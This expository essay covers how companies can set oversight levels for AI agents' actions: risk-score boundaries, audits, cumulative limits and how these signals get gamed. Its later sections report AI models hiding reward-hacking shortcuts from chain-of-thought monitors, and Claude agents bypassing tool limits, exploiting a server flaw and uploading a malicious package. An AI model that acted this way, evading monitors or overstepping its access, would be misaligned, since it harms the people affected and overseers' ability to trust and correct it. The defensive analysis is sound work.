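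The effect of a new score can also fade. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared cases before and after a Texas county adopted risk scores overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect didn't last beyond two months. A company that tests a boundary only in its first weeks could overestimate how much reviewers will respond to it later.

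### What a company can learn at its own boundary

A company can compare the harm from actions with estimates just below and just above $7. The comparison uses harm that happened at each level, so the company doesn't need to know what a blocked action would have done.

Even if the estimates contain errors, the comparison gives the average effect for cases whose measured score is at the cut-off, provided that the measured score determined the treatment and that outcomes otherwise change smoothly with it (Dong and Kolesár, 2021). For the agent, the result would describe actions with an estimate of $7, although their true expected losses vary.

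Detecting a difference in harm between the two sides of a boundary takes many actions. Suppose that actions near the boundary have a 2% chance of being wrong, and that each wrong one costs $350. If notification lets half the errors through and approval lets through a tenth, the rate of harm is 1% with notification and 0.2% with approval. The company would need roughly 1,500 actions on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It should also check whether its dollar estimates cluster at round figures such as $5 and $10, since recorded birth weights cluster at round numbers in the same way.

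Even a clear result applies only near $7. It wouldn't show whether deleting a production table should require approval from two people, just as Valentine and Picard can't rule out that intensive supervision helps people with very high risk scores.

### How many levels to have

Existing products offer two to four choices for handling an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists two in ChatGPT Actions, allow and deny, and four for administrators of the programming tool Cursor: allow, warn, require a further check, and deny.

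Adding a level makes each jump smaller. Suppose the operations agent's company added a quick look by one person, which costs $1.20 and lets 28% of the harm through. This would be the cheapest level for expected losses between $4.55 and $10, according to the boundary formula. The saving is largest at an expected loss of $7, where the total cost falls from $3.70 to $3.16. The notification level saves more, up to $1.47 per action compared with a system that has only levels 0 and 2.

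The new level also creates more disagreement. With errors of a factor of two, two independent estimates of a $7 action lead to different levels 50% of the time without the quick look and 65% with it. However, most of the disagreements are now over a smaller difference in oversight. The chance that one estimate leads to notification or less and the other to full approval falls from 50% to 16%.

A level is hard to assign correctly if its range is narrow compared with the error in the estimates. An action at the logarithmic midpoint of the quick look's range would get that level only 43% of the time. The current range for notification, $0.40 to $7, is much wider, and an action at its midpoint gets the right level 96% of the time. The figure for one-person approval is over 99%. The company has little reason to use more than four levels when its estimates are this rough. It may need fewer if a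 stricter level brings no measurable improvement, as with the supervised defendants.

### Rounding up when uncertain

The simplest remedy is to give borderline actions the higher level. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) sorts agents' tools into three risk tiers and puts unclear cases in the higher tier. For example, a tool that edits calendar events is an unclear case because it could move a legal deadline. *DreamGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents, can pass, hold or block an action, and it holds actions when its evidence is weak.

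Some rounding up is correct when errors are lognormal, because a large underestimate misses the true loss by more dollars than an equally likely overestimate does. If the company knows nothing else about an action, the true loss averages about 27% above the estimate, so an estimate of $5.51 is enough to justify requiring approval. But if most of the agent's actions are known to be low-risk, a high estimate is more likely to be a mistake, and the adjustment should be smaller.

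Going further would add caution but take more of reviewers' time. If the company doubled every estimate, a $14 action would skip human approval 2% of the time instead of 16%, but the $5.60 action would go to a person 75% of the time instead of 37%. Doubling would also only move the jump in oversight from $7 to $3.50, where another pair of nearly equal actions would be treated differently.

### Different thresholds for raising and lowering a level

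A company may set one level for a whole type of action and update it as new data arrive. If the true expected loss is close to the boundary, the level will keep changing. *Eureka* (2026), which is about AI systems that switch between two ways of working, explains that even small errors can cause repeated switching when there is only one threshold. The remedy, called hysteresis, is to use a higher threshold for raising the level than for lowering it.

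Suppose the company estimates the expected loss from a type of action once a month. The true expected loss is $7, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of two. If a single boundary at $7 separates two oversight levels, the level changes about six times a year. If the level rises only when an estimate is above $14 and falls only when one is below $3.50, it changes about twice a year.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that such a gap guarantees a minimum time between switches. The proof assumes that the score changes smoothly and so needs time to cross the gap. A monthly estimate can jump across the gap in one step, so the company gets fewer switches but no guaranteed minimum time between them.

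The drawback is a slower response. If the true loss rises to $10, it takes about three monthly estimates on average before one exceeds $14, and until then each action costs $1.20 more than it would with approval. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) warns that a long delay can also cause repeated swings. For example, a company might repeatedly remove approvals because they had worked, then restore them once the harm returned.

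One way to avoid both problems is to make only lowering the level of oversight difficult. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a person has to authorise every increase in an agent's autonomy, but reductions need no authorisation. The company could then raise the level of oversight as soon as an estimate passes $7. But if nobody finds time to consider lowering it again, false alarms will gradually move more types of action into the approval queue.

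Hysteresis does nothing for a one-off action, which has no previous level.

### Random review and continuous effort

A company can also send a random share of the actions just below the boundary to a reviewer before they run. Suppose 1,000 such actions a year have an average expected loss of $5, and the company reviews 10% of them. The reviews cost $280 more than notifications and prevent $200 of harm, for a net cost of $80. This creates an experiment, which gives stronger evidence than comparing actions on either side of the boundary because chance alone decides which actions get a review. However, it gives little protection, since an action whose risk was underestimated still has a 90% chance of avoiding review.

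Randomness can also smooth out the jump. The chance that an action needs approval could rise steadily from zero at $3.50 to 100% at $10.50. Two nearly equal actions would then have nearly equal chances of needing approval, although one might need it and the other might not. The company would have to accept that some actions above $7 would run without approval.

A smoother approach is to vary how much effort a reviewer puts in. Suppose a minute of review costs $1 and each additional minute halves the harm that gets through. The cheapest review time for an expected loss of L dollars is then:

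minutes = log₂(L × ln 2)

This gives 2.3 minutes for a $7 action and 3.3 minutes for a $14 one. For actions below $1.44, the best time is zero. Above that, every action leaves the same $1.44 of expected harm, so a slightly safer action no longer leaves more harm than a slightly riskier one.

But even a short review has the cost of interrupting someone. If each interruption costs $2, review becomes worthwhile only at about $5.33, where review time jumps from zero to nearly two minutes. The halving is also an assumption, and a company can't easily check that a reviewer gave an action 3.3 minutes of attention.

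Companies can control what reviewers see more easily than how long they think. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers equally among four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
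| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers who saw more evidence took longer and approved fewer unsafe requests. A company could therefore show a short screen for minor actions and add evidence as the risk rises. Reviewers did better with the last screen than with the log, and took less time. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the last screen, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

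### Cumulative limits

None of these remedies stops small risks from adding up. Payment rules deal with this by limiting totals. Under the EU rules in *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a contactless payment of up to €50 needs no further proof of identity, such as a PIN, as long as the payments since the last check total no more than €150 or number no more than five. The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, explains that only one of the two limits applies, so someone could spend €250 in five payments under the limit on number, or make 30 payments of €5 under the limit on the total.

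Britain has moved away from fixed figures. The FCA's *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale* previously set limits of £100 per payment and either £300 in total or five payments in a row. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates guidance in payment services and electronic money approach document* reports that firms may now skip the check for payments they reasonably identify as low-risk, and may use the running total and number of payments to decide.

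The operations agent's company could add up the expected losses of unapproved actions and require a review when the total passes $337.50. If each action has an expected loss of $6, the agent would stop before its 57th action, after 56 had already run. The limit therefore caps the damage but doesn't prevent it. If the agent can list its planned actions in advance, the company can apply the limit to the whole list before anything runs. The total also has to carry over between sessions and agents, or splitting up the work would reset it.

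Claude Code's session limit, by contrast, counts blocked actions, so 100 permitted ones would not trigger it. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for financial agents, keeps a running risk score for the user's requests. The score carried over from earlier turns shrinks by 30% each turn unless certain warning signals have appeared. This prevents an old, minor concern from affecting the rest of a long session. But if the company applied the same decay to a running total of $6 losses, the total would level off at $20 and never trigger a review.

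A limit without decay interrupts legitimate work. The agent's customer emails have an expected loss of $1 each, so 10,000 emails would cause 29 stops. Two reviewers cost $30 per stop, or $870 in total. That is reasonable if the emails share a template that could be wrong, since one review can catch an error that would affect hundreds of messages. If the emails are unrelated, reading 338 of them at each stop would cost far more than $30, and the company would do better to check a sample.

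To catch steps that combine into a forbidden result, the system has to track where information came from. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built records which files an agent derived from which sources and checks each action against the user's original instructions. It blocks an action if that history is incomplete, even when it has found no violation. In tests without human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was used to block actions, it cut the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. People may need this kind of help most when the history is complicated. But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with the log and with the screen designed to make such chains clear.

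## How people and AI systems can game the signals

Gaming the scheme means changing the signals it measures so that an action gets less oversight without becoming any safer. At the $7 boundary, notification and approval cost the operations agent's company the same, so it has no reason to prefer either. But the employee whose refund is waiting prefers notification, because it delays the refund by minutes and approval might delay it until after lunch. If the refund is wrong, the company pays. People in the employee's position want a low risk estimate, and many of them can influence it.

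### Who might do it

| Who | Motive | Exposed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The team that runs the agent | Fewer approvals | Ratings |
| A user in a hurry | Finishing today | Descriptions and size of actions |
| An outside attacker | Getting a harmful action through | Descriptions of actions, reviewers' workload |
| An AI system whose training rewards finished tasks | None needed | Descriptions, stated confidence and size of actions |

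The team often writes the ratings itself, and slight optimism is hard to detect, as when engineers pick the milder of two categories in a risk graph. If the team reconsiders only the ratings that caused delays, it will lower some of them and leave the ratings that were already too low unchanged. After a few years the ratings are too low on average, even if nobody lied and every correction seemed reasonable.

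A user chooses how to word a request and how much of a job to ask for at once. Many people split up their work for good reasons, so a series of small actions isn't suspicious in itself. An attacker usually can't change the ratings but may influence what the agent reads, and therefore how it describes its next step. Someone could also overload reviewers with requests. Turan's simulated reviewer became less reliable with each request beyond its capacity, regardless of who caused the request.

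An AI agent can game the signals without intending to. If finished tasks earn reward during training and approvals interrupt those tasks, training favours whatever wording, stated confidence or step size happens to avoid the interruptions. An agent may also be able to change the records that ratings are based on. Anthropic has published case studies of test scenarios in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Developers can use these scenarios to measure specific failures, but the scenarios don't show how often agents do such things in ordinary use.

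### Tax notches and cash deposits

Economists call a tax boundary a notch if crossing it by one rupee raises the tax rate on a person's whole income. Suppose the rate rises from 10% to 12% when income exceeds 100,000. Someone who earns exactly 100,000 keeps 90,000, but someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 88,880. Anyone who earns between 100,000 and about 102,270 would keep more by earning or reporting only 100,000. An oversight boundary is also a notch, because one more cent of expected loss can mean that an action needs another approval.

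Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied notches in Pakistan's income tax. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of taxpayers at incomes well away from a notch, then compared the curve with the actual numbers near it. If people respond to the notch, there are more taxpayers just below it than the curve predicts, and fewer just above. The bunching below the notches was large and sharp. Even so, most of the taxpayers who would have kept more by earning slightly less stayed where they were, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the notch or couldn't easily adjust. Bunching therefore understates how much people would respond if adjusting were easy. Adjusting may well be easier for AI agents, because training tries many variations and reinforces the ones that earn more reward.

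A cluster below the line doesn't show how people got there. A taxpayer may have worked less or hidden income. Likewise, an employee can avoid an approval by offering smaller refunds or by splitting a refund in two. The line is meant to encourage smaller refunds, which reduce the company's risk, but splitting a refund leaves that risk unchanged.

Splitting is a familiar problem in banking. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, banks have long had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up a deposit to avoid the report is a crime even if the money is legal. Banks add up a customer's cash deposits each day, much as a company could apply cumulative limits to an agent. Banks also look for repeated deposits just under $10,000 over longer periods and report the pattern as suspicious.

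The pattern can also have innocent explanations, such as a shop's insurance covering only a certain amount of cash. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of the tax agency's seizures under this law. In about nine out of ten cases, the money came from legal sources, and many of the owners ran ordinary businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations. Some owners may still have broken the rule against splitting, but the pattern did not reliably identify money launderers.

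### What happened when training penalised a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) tested this kind of monitoring on reward hacking, where a model earns reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. It found that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching only actions and outputs, even when the monitor is a weaker model. But under too much training pressure to satisfy the monitor, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept taking shortcuts.

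Google came across the same problem by accident in a small training run, not part of any production model, where a penalty for shortcuts also reached the written reasoning. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

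Anyone who judged this run by the model's vocabulary would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. If the 26% increase reflects an equal increase in shortcuts, there would be 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to 459, while acknowledged ones would have fallen only from 888 to 801.

An example with invented rewards shows why this happens. A model earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses 0.5 points if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Honest work succeeds 60% of the time, while a shortcut always appears to succeed.

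| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts makes the shortcuts it mentions less rewarding than honest work, as intended. But shortcuts it doesn't mention now get the highest reward, so training reinforces them. Mentions were a useful signal only because the model had no reason to hide its shortcuts, and the penalty gave it one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

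For oversight, the monitor's miss rate matters more than the number of alarms. A monitor that relied on mentions would have missed 11% of shortcuts at the start of Google's run and 36% at the end. A company that still used the first figure to set its boundaries would let through more than three times the harm it expected, while the falling number of alarms made the agent look as if it was improving.

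*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this run to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That may not be enough. A research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, describes early results from toy environments where models lost reward if their final output mentioned a certain form of cheating. Their reasoning stopped mentioning it too, although nobody had penalised the reasoning. A company can create similar pressure without training a model, for example by repeatedly rewriting an agent's instructions until fewer actions go to a person.

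### Whether an agent's own account should count

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups Claude's unintended actions into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

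Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a site about unsolved murders, it filled out a form indicating that it might have information about one of them, and the form went to the police. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

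An agent's description of an action can be true and still be useless for rating it. An agent could truthfully have described the Philadelphia submission as "performing an example task on a web page", and a reviewer who saw only that description might well have approved it. The form's address and contents would have shown that the agent was sending the police a tip about a murder. Even the text of a request may not show where it leads, as in the link-shortening cases, so a program has to rate the actual destination.

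An agent's account can also be wrong about something essential, as another Anthropic investigation shows. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had said, based on the models' written reasoning, that they apparently believed their targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" on that basis.

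The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted the model from several points in the record and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw each tool result without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

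Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no attempt to conceal evidence. Even so, when Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. They caught the other incidents. Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see the agent's messages, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

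An agent's report of danger should therefore count, because an agent trying to finish its task has little reason to invent one. Its assurance that an action is safe deserves much less weight, because it would say the same about an unsafe action it had rationalized.

### Defences and their costs

A company can act on this difference by letting an agent's account raise the oversight level set by the measured signals but never lower it. A warning that a deletion might affect customers can raise the level, but a claim that the deletion is harmless has no effect, so the agent gains nothing by making it. This rule excludes some true information. For example, even if 1,000 files really are the agent's own temporary files, it can't avoid an approval by saying so. The company can use some of this information by letting the agent point to evidence that a program then checks, such as the log of who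 created the files.

The more serious problem is that giving a warning delays the agent. If training penalises delays, the warnings will disappear, just as mentions did in Google's run. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the consequences of a warning out of the agent's reward, and even then it is unclear how long candid warnings would last.

Measured signals are harder to manipulate because they come from the action itself. A program can look up the amount of a refund, the number of recipients or the age of a backup without asking the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But someone has to build and maintain such checks for every tool, and no lookup can show whether an email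 would mislead a customer. Relying only on actions also misses the kind of evidence that Baker and colleagues found in the written reasoning. The evidence that these checks work comes largely from replaying incidents developers already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the checks would handle new kinds.

Someone with no stake in the result could rate the signals that need judgement. The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors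 at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much independent raters help without the rechecks. Independent raters cost money and know the system less well, and they may be too strict if managers blame them for accidents but not for delays. Using a different AI model as the rater means the rater has no direct stake in the task, but the two models may make the same mistakes.

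A company needs random audits to check its risk estimates, and they can also discourage gaming if nobody knows in advance which actions they will cover. The company should therefore draw the sample only after the ratings are final. With a 5% audit rate, a team that underrates one action has a 5% chance of having it checked. If it underrates 20, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Audits therefore deter repeated underrating better than a single instance, and the company has to pay for every check. They can't deter an AI agent that never learns about them, although its developers can use the results to see what to fix.

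The sample must include cases that seem safe. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 records in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search missed a set of records in which Claude turned out to have had access too, and the fourth incident was in that set. A later scan started from about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

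The company can also watch for clusters with the economists' method. In this invented example, a smooth curve through the rest of the data gives the expected number of actions in each range:

| Estimated expected loss | Expected actions | Actual actions |
|---|---|---|
| $5 to $6 | 190 | 193 |
| $6 to $7 | 170 | 290 |
| $7 to $8 | 155 | 100 |
| $8 to $9 | 140 | 138 |

Chance would typically move the second figure by about 13, so an excess of 120 needs an explanation. If people were only underrating actions, each of those actions would move from above the boundary to below it, and the excess below would be about equal to the gap above. Here the excess is more than twice the gap, which suggests that people are also splitting larger actions into smaller ones. The company would still have to look at individual cases, because honest estimates cluster at round numbers and some people will have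 made their actions safer.

This check takes little work but needs many actions, so it can't reveal gaming in an action an agent takes ten times a year. It also finds the kind of gaming that costs the company least. Underrating a $7.50 action to avoid an approval costs the company an average of 20 cents. Rating the deletion of the production table as harmless would cost it $1,930, but that action would not appear in the cluster because its estimate would be near zero, among thousands of log reads. Only an audit or a measured signal is likely to find it.

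Clusters also undermine the comparison of harm just above and just below a boundary, because the actions below it would include disguised ones. McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, developed a test for jumps in the number of cases at a boundary, and a company should run such a test before trusting the comparison.

### Whether to publish the rule

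Publishing the rule lets users contest a rating and outsiders check whether the company followed its own policy, but it also shows everyone where the boundaries are. Secrecy protects less than it seems to, because people who use the system every day see which requests it holds and will learn roughly where the boundaries are. They could then game a rule that customers and regulators don't know well enough to criticise.

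Anthropic tried secrecy in a related setting. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave weakened answers to some requests without telling the user, though its cybersecurity and biology restrictions came with a visible notice. Anthropic estimated that the hidden restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. A day later, Fortune reported that Anthropic had changed course, although it would continue to downgrade some requests. These restrictions applied to a model's answers rather than an agent's actions, but hidden oversight rules would have a similar drawback, because people who don't know that a rule affected them can't report that it was wrong.

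The American tax agency publishes its tax rates and bracket boundaries but keeps secret the formula it uses to select returns for audit. A company could similarly publish its signals, the boundaries between oversight levels, its error rates and the reasons for them, and keep secret only which actions it audits. Publication probably helps accountability more than gaming when the signals are hard to fake, such as whether a backup exists. It could help gaming more if the level of oversight depends mostly on how someone describes an action.

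AI systems can also use what a company publishes. OpenAI reports an increase in "metagaming", its term for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside its current scenario. OpenAI considers metagaming harmless in itself but necessary for evading monitoring, and warns that it may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning. Before publishing its rule, a company should therefore test the scheme with an agent that has read the rule and compare the ratings and outcomes with those of an agent that hasn't.
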